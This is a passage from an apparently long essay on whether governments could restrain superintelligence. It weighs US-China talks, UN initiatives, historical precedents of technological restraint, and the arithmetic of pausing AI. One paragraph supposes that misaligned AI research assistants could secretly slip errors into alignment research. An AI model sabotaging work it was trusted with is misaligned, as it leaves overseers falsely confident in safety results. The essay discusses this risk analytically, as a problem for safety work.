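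Barrett's model helps explain why this agreement was possible. The agreement requires so little that neither side has much reason to leave. It could still fail, because a government whose secret project went wrong might say nothing, and the other side would have no inspectors to find out. But shared tests could help the two governments reach similar views of the danger, and if the channel worked during a real incident, each side would have some evidence that the other tells the truth even when it is embarrassing. The MIRI draft also starts with confidence-building.

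The presidents met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that, according to Bessent, they agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. Bessent also said that Washington would restrict sales of advanced chips to China. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) quotes Trump telling the other APEC leaders, on the day he spoke of joint guardrails, that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". He evidently wants guardrails on how governments use AI and respond to accidents, but no limit on how capable it becomes.

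Beijing's position on slowing down is less clear. In September, according to Business Today's *Trump Xi meet*, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "under human control", and Xinhua reported that he repeated this in Shenzhen. In a Reuters report carried by ThePrint, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment said the Chinese side had expressed concern about whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough. Beijing does not appear to have publicly offered to slow down. Xi has also urged countries to take advantage of open-source AI and offered to help developing nations build their own capabilities. Many of them would welcome the help, but publishing models freely would conflict with a treaty meant to stop dangerous ones from spreading.

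China might accept limits if the United States proposed them, but nobody knows because the United States has refused to. While Washington rejects any slowdown, a Chinese leader can praise human control with little risk of being held to it. But an agreement would need a lot of trust. In The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*, Bessent says there is "no day after tomorrow" if China wins. A government that believes this would be tempted to leave a treaty at the first sign of cheating, and Beijing may feel the same about an American victory.

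Other countries have tried to go further through the United Nations. At the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that our societies were undergoing an experiment "without a plan and without consent" (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). Brookings reports that the United States took part only at working level.

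António Guterres, whose term as UN secretary-general ends in December 2026, then called a special summit on AI safety in Barbados, where he asked member states to begin discussing a common framework for managing AI risks. He wanted it in place by next year, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules* reports that it would include common safety measures, coordinated testing and independent evaluation of frontier models. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* quotes him as saying the purpose was "not to stop innovation". The summit aimed at principles that each country could adapt to its own system, rather than a treaty or binding rules, according to Mediafax's Romanian report *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*.

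Such a framework would not restrain a state that wanted to race, but it could give countries without frontier developers a common definition of adequate testing. Some of those countries have leverage. Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* reports that 32 states and the European Commission had signed a Norwegian and Finnish call for control of frontier models. In a video message to the summit, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed a similar call from Paris. He proposed requiring developers to accept its principles before they could sell in the signatories' markets. Such a penalty could hold a treaty together, because a company that refused would lose customers even if its own government took no action. It would have less effect on a government that built superintelligence for its own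 use rather than for sale.

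## What past restraint of technology shows

Many people who think nobody can hold AI back believe, more broadly, that somebody will build any technology that is possible to build and gives its owner an advantage. If they are right, laws and treaties might delay superintelligence but could never prevent it.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) defend a strong version of this view in *The future of AI is already written*. Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who wrote *The Closing Window*) and his co-authors run Mechanize, a start-up whose goal is to automate the whole economy. They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the water still reaches the valley floor. Their main evidence is that people often invent the same thing independently. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France separately found the same way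 to smelt aluminium. In 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day.

These examples show that an invention rarely depends on one inventor, so a developer is unlikely to prevent superintelligence by dropping out. But nobody was trying to stop Hall or Héroult, so their discovery is little evidence about what happens when governments forbid something. Inventions can also come slowly. Grace points out that Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but that nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though infections were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

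Barnett and his co-authors also describe failed attempts at control. Catholic monarchies censored the printing press, Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, and the United States restricted strong encryption in the 1990s. In each case people could smuggle or copy what the government wanted to contain, as they could with the published weights of an AI model. But the leading powers had not all agreed to go without the technology in any of these cases.

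Barnett and colleagues accept that people may be able to delay or regulate a powerful technology, but deny that they can forgo it. If true, their thesis counts against a permanent ban much more than against pacing development. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, rejects the thesis and argues that people can influence which technologies come first.

### Why competition matters more than invention

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) cites the historian Alex Roland, who thinks of technology as opening a door that people may or may not walk through. Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, agrees that technology opens the door but told the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025 that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

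*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) summarizes a 2015 paper in which Dafoe argues that any group can ignore a new technology for a while, but if another group uses it to become richer or stronger, the first must eventually adopt it too or lose its resources to the second. In his view, people are therefore free in the short run and on a small scale, but competition limits which ways of life survive in the long run. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, similarly argue that leaders speed up the adoption of technology when they fear attack or coercion by other countries. Their argument is about adoption, though, and most countries adopt technology that others have already invented.

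Dafoe's favourite example is Japan. The Tokugawa shoguns brought gunmakers together in one place and paid them not to make guns, and he says Japan then did without firearms for roughly 200 years. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade. Within about 15 years, a revolution had begun to turn Japan into a modern industrial power. Historians doubt that the Japanese gave up guns so completely, since farmers kept many to drive animals off their crops. But Japan did fall far behind in military technology, which was safe only until a stronger outsider came.

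This should worry someone who wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, because any country outside the ban could force an end to it, as Perry did in Japan. But 200 years would be more than enough for someone who wants ten more years for alignment research.

Competition also favours only technologies that are useful to those who adopt them, and a superintelligence would be no use to a developer who lost control of it. Normally, people who adopt something harmful lose out and others learn from their mistake. If the first mistake killed everyone, nobody could learn from it, so leaders would have to foresee the danger. Dafoe borrows the term "vicarious selection" for such foresight, as when engineers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of crashing an aeroplane. But leaders who misjudge the danger will choose badly, and methods for testing the dangers of superintelligence in advance are still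 poor.

Kulveit, an AI researcher, objects that Barnett and his co-authors ignore how humanity's ability to act collectively might change. Humanity isn't very coordinated now, but it could become so. Provinces that once fought each other have often joined the same state and no longer needed to arm against each other. This is a fair objection to the claim that the future is already fixed, but it doesn't show that humanity will become coordinated in time.

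### Nuclear weapons

Past cases are easier to compare with AI if we ask the same questions about each: how large an advantage people expected from the technology, how easily others could detect a breach, how many actors mattered, whether there was a substitute, and what caused the restraint.

Nuclear weapons offered an enormous military advantage, but states have abandoned most of the 31 to 38 weapons programmes they started or considered. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine do today.

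Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the five it recognizes as nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament. The United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026) counts 191 parties. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, by the American think tank CSIS, notes that only North Korea has withdrawn, and that no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections.

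The nuclear powers have kept their side of the bargain less well. SIPRI (2026), a Swedish research institute, estimates that the world had 12,187 warheads in January 2026, and reports that all nine nuclear states were modernizing their arsenals. The total is far below the peak of around 70,000 in the 1980s, but *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) reports that the number of warheads available for use had grown by about 130 in a year. The treaty's 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without consensus (Kimball, 2026, *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*). Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes the 2026 failure mainly to a dispute over a paragraph about Iran.

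It is hard to tell how much of the restraint is due to the treaty. Inspections make cheating riskier, and reactors, enrichment plants and test explosions are hard to hide, though inspectors missed Iraq's secret programme before 1991. But countries that didn't want the bomb were also more willing to sign. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that quantitative studies of the treaty's effect have reached different results. Other causes clearly mattered. American protection gave West Germany, Japan and South Korea a partial substitute for their own bombs, and Washington pressed South Korea and Taiwan hard to stop their programmes.

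The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is a good precedent for keeping most countries out of a dangerous technology, but a poor one for making the leaders stop, because the five recognized nuclear powers already had their weapons and kept them. Hedley Bull, a scholar of international relations, observed at the time that such agreements served the superpowers' shared interest in preserving the existing distribution of power. An AI treaty modelled on the NPT might appeal to the United States and China for the same reason, while leaving them free to race each other.

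### Biological weapons

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. His advisers thought germs were unreliable weapons, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 then banned the development and stockpiling of biological weapons worldwide, but it did not provide for routine inspections.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly expanded its bioweapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was after a senior Soviet scientist defected in 1989, and Moscow admitted the cause of the deaths only in 1992.

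Of the two governments that made this promise, only the one that had already lost interest in the weapons kept it. The Soviet laboratories were easy to hide because much of their equipment also had legitimate medical uses. Algorithmic research on AI is similarly easy to hide, which is why the draft AI treaty relies partly on interviews and whistleblowers. The Soviet programme lasted well over a decade without those methods, which might have exposed it earlier.

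### Genetic engineering and human cloning

In July 1974, eleven scientists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, in which researchers join genetic material from different organisms. They feared the experiments might create new pathogens. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied until February 1975, when about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules. The riskier an experiment seemed, the more secure its laboratory had to be, and the group advised against some experiments altogether. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines in 1976 and loosened them within a few years, after the feared dangers had not appeared.

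Asilomar is the clearest precedent for pacing, but the people who asked for the pause were doing the experiments themselves, whereas most of those who signed the 2023 letter on AI were not training frontier models. Few laboratories could do the work, and they depended on public grants and on publishing their results, so a breach would have been hard to hide and bad for a researcher's career. The pause also delayed research by only months. There was hardly any industry yet (Genentech, the first major company in the field, was founded in 1976), whereas today's AI developers have investors, customers and secrets to protect.

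Researchers have held back from cloning people for much longer. After the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1996 suggested that human cloning might be possible, dozens of countries banned it. A non-binding UN declaration opposed it in 2005. No one has produced credible evidence of a cloned baby. Grace finds this striking because countries held back with little explicit coordination, even though she thinks altering human reproduction could make a country more competitive.

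Barnett and colleagues admit that human cloning looks like a counterexample, but answer that any competitive advantage from it would take decades or centuries to appear. This is a good point, since a cloned child takes as long to grow up as any other. Most couples who struggle to conceive can also use other treatments, and the procedure is dangerous. Dolly the sheep was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. Demand for human cloning was therefore rather weak, which made it easier for public revulsion to prevent it.

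The related ban on editing the genes of babies had much the same support, but in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had broken it. China imprisoned him, and the norm survived, which was possible because his experiment endangered only a few children. A norm that stops everyone except one determined scientist is very useful against gene editing, but it might be useless against superintelligence, because a single violation could endanger far more people.

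### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons were cheap and useful chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans, but scientists found that they destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries agreed to cut production, and they later agreed to end it. Every UN member has joined, and they have phased out nearly 99% of the chemicals the treaty controls.

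A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell the replacements. Calculations based on American government figures also suggest that the United States did not face a prisoner's dilemma, because cutting CFCs would have prevented enough skin cancers to benefit the country even if nobody else had made cuts.

The treaty used trade measures to draw in countries that cared less about the ozone layer. Members could not buy the controlled chemicals, or later certain products containing them, from countries outside the treaty. Scott Barrett, whose model of self-enforcing treaties appeared above, thinks these measures were important to the treaty's success, and his pollution example shows why. Joining cost a country 2.5 and brought it only 1, a net loss of 1.5 whatever the others did. If each member's trade measures cost an outsider 0.25, then with six members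 an outsider also loses 1.5 and is no better off than if it joined. With seven, it does better to join, and each new member increases the loss for those still outside. Macron's idea of closing markets to AI developers who reject common principles could work in the same way if enough large markets took part.

Breaches could also be detected from a distance. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical had been rising for several years. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell again. Air sampling can't detect an AI training run, although a large one uses a lot of electricity.

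### Autonomous weapons

Governments are now trying to restrain one military use of AI, autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. Talks on limiting these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have gone on for more than a decade. The convention has 128 members and decides by consensus, so any member can block a new rule.

The latest UN conference on autonomous weapons ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Its members gave themselves two more years to work out an instrument, without committing to binding limits. Before the conference, 163 states had backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly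 soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", and Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the others settled for "develop". The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* reports that Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

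The experts who will draft the instrument may still recommend that it become a binding protocol. According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed two days before the talks ended that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI. But the American delegation did not want a binding rule.

Drones that choose their own targets offer a large and immediate advantage because they keep working when the enemy jams their radio link. Dozens of countries can build or buy drones. Breaches are also hard to prove. According to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), public information doesn't always establish how far a person was involved in an attack. A change of software could also make a legal drone illegal.

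Autonomous weapons are the most discouraging case for advocates of restraint, since they involve AI and today's leading powers, and a large majority of states wanted tighter limits than they got. One important difference from superintelligence is that a general has little reason to think his own side's autonomous drones will wipe out his country, so the leading powers see much less to gain from giving them up together.

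### Whether AI is harder

| Technology | Expected advantage | Could others see a breach? | Who mattered | Substitute | Main causes of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Very large, military | Often | A few dozen states | Protection by an ally | Pressure, guarantees, inspections |
| Biological weapons | Doubtful, military | Rarely | A few states | Nuclear weapons | Low military value, revulsion |
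| Recombinant DNA | Large, mostly scientific at first | Usually | Leading laboratories and funders | Safer experiments | Scientists' own caution |
| Human cloning | Small and slow | Probably, in time | Any capable clinic | Other fertility treatments | Revulsion, weak demand |
| CFCs | Moderate, commercial | Yes | A few producers, then all states | New chemicals | Health risks, substitutes, trade measures |
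| Autonomous weapons | Large, military | Rarely | Dozens of states | Weapons under human control | No binding restraint yet |
| Superintelligence | Potentially enormous, military and commercial | Large data centres yes, research rarely | A few companies, mainly in two states | Present and specialized AI, for some uses | No binding restraint yet |

Only the last row combines a great military advantage with a great commercial one, private developers and research that outsiders can hardly see. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) emphasizes the first two. It argues that conventional weapons can replace chemical, biological and nuclear weapons for most military purposes, but that AI has no substitute for either military or economic purposes. Every advance in civilian AI also helps the military. If either military rivalry between states or commercial competition ended, the other would continue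 to drive development.

Each new AI model also brings in revenue that can pay for the next. By contrast, the nuclear-powered aircraft that the United States worked on for years and then cancelled would have been worth nothing until it flew safely. No single institution can cancel AI, whereas earlier projects often belonged to one that could cancel them.

People want cures, income and security rather than superintelligence for its own sake, so the claim that AI has no substitutes goes too far. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* proposes exceptions for medical AI that has proper oversight and avoids dangerous generality. If such systems and today's chatbots delivered much of what people hope for, they would make a ban on superintelligence easier to accept, as new chemicals did for the ban on CFCs. But they would not provide the military supremacy that a government might hope to gain from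 superintelligence, so governments would still have a reason to cheat.

Inspectors could help restrain AI by tracking the chips that frontier training needs, much as they track enriched uranium and plutonium. For now, these chips give them more to check than they had in the Soviet germ laboratories.

Superintelligence might also destroy whoever builds it. Grace argues that if this is likely, such AI is useless to its makers, so they have no underlying economic incentive to build it, though they might still do so by mistake. The argument is strong where the makers recognize the danger, but past cases suggest that danger to oneself isn't always enough to deter people. The Soviet bioweapons programme worked on smallpox and plague, which could have spread back to Soviet citizens. Nuclear states have built weapons that could lead to their own destruction, because each expected to be safer with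 them than without.

Nuclear states can also own bombs without exploding them. They have not used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, but they have shown less restraint in building them. With superintelligence, restraint may have to come earlier, because training and testing the system could already be dangerous. The nuclear precedent is weaker for restraint at the building stage.

### Counting what nobody built

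Famous cases may give a distorted picture of how often people hold back. Maas, a researcher on AI governance, has collected about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed, declined or abandoned a technology. They include Edward Teller's idea for a ten-gigaton bomb, radioactive "death dust" weapons, an early Soviet computer network, and weather control, which the United States had tried in the Vietnam War. Some of the technologies in the collection seemed nearly inevitable at the time. Maas concludes that restraint has been more common than most people suppose, which should make us slightly more hopeful about AI but doesn't show that restraint would be easy or wise.

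Technologies that nobody deployed are hard to count because they leave few traces. Suppose that 100 technologies would have given someone an advantage, and people built 60 and gave up 40. If historians know about 90% of the first group but only 20% of the second, they will count 54 that were built and 8 that were given up. Restraint will seem to have happened in 13% of cases instead of 40%. *No True Scotland*, on the newsletter criticalmaas, describes a similar bias in the study of ancient societies. Wooden structures like the enormous towers near modern Peshawar burned down, so people now judge the ancient world mostly by what it built in stone.

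The same difficulty means we can't turn the 160 cases into a success rate. If they came from 320 promising technologies, people held back half the time, and if they came from 16,000, only 1% of the time. Many of the cases also need further research. A government that cancels a project because it is too expensive or two ministries are quarrelling hasn't shown that it would give up something useful for safety. Only a few of the cases seem to reflect real concern about risks, treaties, reputation or public opinion.

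South Africa built six nuclear bombs and then dismantled them, though the threats around it were receding by then. This one case is enough to disprove the claim that people always build whatever gives them an advantage. But however many such cases there are, we can't use them to estimate how likely the United States and China are to hold back superintelligence, because none of them closely resembles that situation.

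Successful restraint has also usually been imperfect. The years each member has spent in the NPT add up to roughly 9,000, and one member has withdrawn. If that rate continued, the chance of at least one more withdrawal among 191 members in the next ten years would be about 19%. This estimate is rough because it rests on a single event and most members were never likely to build a bomb. It also leaves out countries such as Iraq and Libya, which pursued nuclear weapons while they were members. The world has lived with nine nuclear states and occasional cheating because one more nuclear state has not so far meant a nuclear war. If one uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone, a ban that worked as well as the NPT could provide valuable time, but relying on it for a century would be frightening.

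## Whether restraint would buy alignment, and at what cost

If governments agreed on limits and everyone kept to them, people would have more time to work out how to build an aligned superintelligence, but the limits alone would not produce one. According to Premise 5, the alignment gained in that time is worth more than what is lost through the delay. Whether this is true depends on how people use the time, how quickly their work makes AI safer, and what else changes while the limits are in force.

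### Three things to do with the time

Carlsmith would use the time mainly for alignment research, with AI doing much of the work. Human alignment researchers are few and slow, while a developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once. If AI assistance multiplied today's researchers' output by twenty, they could solve a ten-year problem in six months. But the rules would have to let them use capable models and plenty of computing power. If a halt left them with models too weak to help, the problem would still take ten years.

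These AI assistants might be misaligned themselves. A model working against people could slip errors into the research, and researchers who relied on it would think they were safer than they were. People would have to check results they could not have produced. Checking a result is often easier than finding it, as with a mathematical proof, but nobody yet has a comparable way to check that a superintelligence will behave well. Carlsmith thinks the chance of making AI researchers safe is good enough to justify a serious attempt. Amodei sounds more confident, writing that with the right choices people can make the risks of AI "very small". thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. thezvi agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but success with today's systems is limited evidence about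 a superintelligence.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that even today's geniuses could solve the alignment problem. They want a long halt in which people first find ways to make humans more intelligent. If scientists needed five years to develop a safe method that worked on embryos, the children needed 20 years to grow up, and they then spent ten years on alignment, the halt would have to last 35 years. Carlsmith also expects anything that depends on biological brains to take more than a decade. He adds that enhanced people might seek power too, so everyone else would need reasons to trust them.

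Emulating a human brain on a computer might be faster, because an emulation could run at high speed and in many copies. Carlsmith thinks this technology is still far off and cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work on it directly. AI could speed up their work, but only if the halt allowed that use of AI.

Carlsmith also doubts that a halt could last for decades. At the recent pace of algorithmic progress, a hidden project with a tenth of the leading developers' computing power would catch up with them in a little over two years if they paused. He thinks an agreement could plausibly hold for a few years, a timescale much better suited to AI-assisted research than to raising a generation of smarter people.

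The third proposal is to build powerful tools instead of systems that combine high capability with generality (they can do many kinds of task) and autonomy (they act without supervision). Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, favors such tools because that combination worries him. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins, for example, is highly capable but narrow, and it does nothing until somebody runs it.

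Such tools could deliver some of the benefits of AI during the delay. But it is hard to keep a general model from becoming autonomous, because a customer can give it a goal, connect it to other software and leave it running. Companies already sell AI agents that work this way. Carlsmith expects humanity to lose more by giving up the combination than Aguirre hopes. Carlsmith sees tools as a stage on the way to safe superintelligence, because he thinks it would be a serious mistake never to build superintelligence and that no ban could prevent it forever. Someone who, like Miotti, only wants people to stay alive and in control could be content with tools for as long as a ban held.

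### What a year of delay costs

Around 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that did what people intended might cure most of what kills them. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. The patient may be sensible to wait for a better surgeon, but could die by waiting too long.

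Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. On average, people alive today have about 40 years left. If safe superintelligence led to medicine that gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 more years. Launching then raises life expectancy if (1 − *P*) × 1,400 is more than 40, where *P* is the chance that the launch kills everyone. This holds for any *P* up to about 97%. That limit depends heavily on how much the medicine extends life. If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

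Most people who want restraint are considering a delay rather than a permanent ban, so it is more useful to ask what one more year would achieve. Suppose launching today carries a 20% risk of killing everyone. The expected number of survivors is then 6.4 billion of the world's 8 billion people. If everyone waits a year, about 60 million people die in the meantime, which leaves 7.94 billion. Launching then gives more than 6.4 billion expected survivors if the risk has fallen below about 19.4%, so the year is worthwhile if research cuts the risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points.

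About 0.75% of people die each year, so Carlsmith's rule is that, for the sake of people alive now, a year's delay should cut AI risk by at least 0.75 percentage points. This is simpler and slightly stricter than a rule that accounts for the chance that the people who die during the delay would have died in the launch anyway. If the AI risk is 20%, they would have had only an 80% chance of surviving the launch, so the delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.75% × 0.8, or 0.6 points. In general, if the background risk is *m* per year and the AI risk is *P*, the threshold is about *m*(1 − *P*).

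For the survival of civilisation, the relevant background risk is other existential catastrophes, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Carlsmith assumes this risk is 0.1% a year, or roughly 10% over a century. A year of restraint then has to cut AI risk by only 0.1 percentage points to offset this risk. He thinks research could quite easily achieve more than either figure, "maybe not for decades, but at least for years".

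This arithmetic rests on four assumptions:

- Safe superintelligence would remove the background risks completely and at once.
- Unsafe superintelligence would kill everyone.
- The background risks would stay the same during the delay.
- Everyone would observe the restraint, and it would end at the right time.

The first assumption matters most. If safe superintelligence removed only half of the background risk, the required cut would fall by at least half. If it removed none, people would gain by waiting even if AI became no safer. The assumption seems too optimistic, because treatments take time to reach people. Carlsmith also wouldn't be surprised if the years after a successful launch were still dangerous.

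The third assumption could be wrong in either direction. Aguirre's tools might lead to cures during the delay, which would make waiting less harmful. Bostrom accepts that effective anti-ageing treatments could make a delay of 50 years reasonable, though he doesn't estimate how likely they are. On the other hand, existing AI might help terrorists make biological weapons. If the yearly risk of other existential catastrophes rose from 0.1% to 1%, a year's delay would have to achieve ten times as much to offset that risk. Carlsmith's biggest doubt about a long delay is that the world might become more dangerous in this way.

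Bostrom's models use a yearly death risk of 2.5%, because that rate, held constant, gives an average of 40 more years of life. Carlsmith thinks this rate is too high. He seems right about a short delay, because far fewer than 2.5% of people die in a given year. During a delay lasting decades, today's population would grow old and its death rate would rise closer to Bostrom's figure.

The larger disagreement is about whose lives count. Bostrom considers only people who already exist, while Carlsmith finds it a glaring moral omission to ignore future generations when humanity's whole future is at risk. Bostrom apparently commented on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he would not argue that his viewpoint is the correct one. Carlsmith also doubts that Bostrom's model describes what living people want. If it did, people should already be obsessed with surviving until superintelligence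 arrives, but hardly anyone is.

Whether the 35-year halt is worthwhile depends heavily on whether one considers only people alive today or the survival of civilisation. At 60 million deaths a year, 2.1 billion people would die during the halt, or 26% of those alive today. Someone who puts the present risk at 20% and cares only about living people should reject the halt even if it would make AI perfectly safe, because launching now would save 80% of them in expectation and the halt at most 74%. For civilisation, the halt carries a 3.4% chance of some other catastrophe, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the AI risk from 20% to below about 17%. Yudkowsky and Soares put the present risk close to 100%. At 99%, the halt would be better even for living people if it brought the risk below 98.6%.

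### When safety research slows

The first year of a pause may be much more productive than the fifth. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and research cuts it by 5 points in the first year, then by 2, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.05 in the next four. Extending the pause is worthwhile through the third year for people alive now, and through the fourth for civilisation. The risk after four years would still be about 12%, which is appalling, but on these figures a fifth year would do more harm than good.

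However, the rule accounts for only the next year. If researchers expected a breakthrough within ten years that would cut the risk from 12% to 2%, waiting through several years of little progress would be right. In that case 91% of living people would survive, compared with 88% if developers launched at once. So people deciding whether to end a pause would need a forecast of safety research as well as its latest results.

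Bostrom assumes that progress cuts the remaining risk by a steady percentage each year. The best time to launch is then as soon as the gain from waiting another year no longer exceeds the background risk. The table starts from a 50% AI risk. The first column of results comes from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the other two apply the same method to Carlsmith's figures, assuming that safe superintelligence eliminates the background risk.

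| Yearly fall in the remaining AI risk | Best delay at 2.5% background risk | At 0.75% (deaths today) | At 0.1% (other catastrophes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.9 years | 5.5 years | 8.4 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19 years | 38 years |
| 1% | None | 16 years | 170 years |

The 170-year figure shouldn't be taken literally, since nobody can assume risks will stay constant for that long, and the 16- and 19-year figures are too long because living people would age. But in both columns that count only living people, the best delay is longest when progress is moderate. If research is fast, a short delay brings most of the benefit, and if it is very slow, people gain little by waiting.

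Even the best delay leaves some risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, developers would launch at a risk of about 19% in the first column, 7% in the second and 1% in the third. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) likewise found that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people should accept more. Carlsmith therefore criticizes advocates who would continue a pause until there is something like a proof of safety. But his reasoning applies only if the background risk is real and superintelligence would reduce it, and those who demand proof may doubt that superintelligence would do so.

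Bostrom advises developing AI quickly, then slowing down before deploying it. He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system ready to deploy, because they can then test that system and use it to help with the research. At the rates he assumes for illustration, the risk roughly halves in the first 16 months, then falls by only about a quarter over the next five years. If such a system existed today, the best pause in his model would be about 16 months for a risk of 20% or 50%, and about six years for a risk of 80%.

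Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls this accelerationism and finds it abhorrent in present circumstances. One practical objection is that restraint may be hardest when Bostrom recommends it, because several developers could be weeks from deployment, each afraid of losing everything to a rival. Barnett's warning that governments may lose the means to restrain AI also counts against waiting until the end. Carlsmith wants to "build the brakes" early, which would keep Bostrom's late pause possible without requiring a full halt now.

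In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) thinks slowing down is not enough either. Amodei's first pacing essay reminded him of someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows to 50 when he should stop. The comparison is fair if developers would notice a fatal danger only when it was too late to avoid it. If tests can reveal the danger in time to stop, slowing down makes development much safer, so the choice between pacing and stopping depends partly on how good the tests are.

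### The power of those who enforce the limits

Carlsmith's most serious concern about restraint is that it might put dangerous amounts of power in a few hands. A national regulator can approve AI systems without owning any, but nobody is neutral enough to do this for rival states. To show an international body that its next model is safe, the United States might have to reveal how the model works, and some of the inspectors might secretly work for China. States could avoid this problem by sharing all their secrets, by merging their work into a single project, or by letting one state dominate and decide for everyone. The last two would give a small group control over both the rules and the most powerful AI.

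Enforcement creates further dangers. Ensuring that nobody was doing secret research on algorithms would require watching researchers all over the world, and Carlsmith finds that much surveillance frightening. Bostrom adds that a halt with an exemption for national security would move AI from companies to armies, with less public oversight and a greater risk that someone uses it to seize power.

But unrestrained development could also concentrate power. If one company built a superintelligence it could control, its executives might become more powerful than any government. Countries that don't expect humans to lose control of AI might therefore support limits to stop a rival from dominating them. Carlsmith suggests dividing enforcement among independent bodies, publishing what they do, and making their powers expire unless governments renew them. A single expiry date would encourage the stockpiling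 described earlier, so staggering the dates would be safer. Governments would still have to justify renewing each power, but the limits wouldn't all end on the same day.

A regime could also reserve advanced AI for a few states, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes only five nuclear powers. People elsewhere would depend on those states for medicines and other products of AI. Bostrom notes that poor people tend to have fewer years left than rich people, even though poor countries have younger populations. In his model, people who are poor, old or sick have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should want superintelligence sooner than the healthy, comfortable people who would probably negotiate a halt.

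The states in charge could offer everyone else access to approved models, as the MIRI draft treaty does for countries that join. That would spread the benefits without spreading the ability to train dangerous AI, but one of those states might cut off a country that displeased it. A guaranteed right of access and a share in the decisions would make the arrangement fairer. Going without restraint would also be unequal, because a few companies in two countries may build superintelligence while everyone else bears the risk without having had a say.

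### Leaving AI to authoritarian states

Amodei calls a halt undesirable partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. A halt by democracies alone would carry this risk, and even a mutual pause could give China time to catch up. A government with very capable AI might not need the cooperation of soldiers, police or officials, so a dictatorship that built such AI first might never fall. Carlsmith thinks people worried about AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this trade-off.

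*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* replies to Amodei that authoritarianism is internal to a country and doesn't by itself make the country a threat to others. This is true, and democracies have also invaded other countries. But it doesn't fully answer him, because a state that leaves others alone today might behave differently if it became overwhelmingly powerful. The same reasoning gives other countries grounds to fear a dominant United States.

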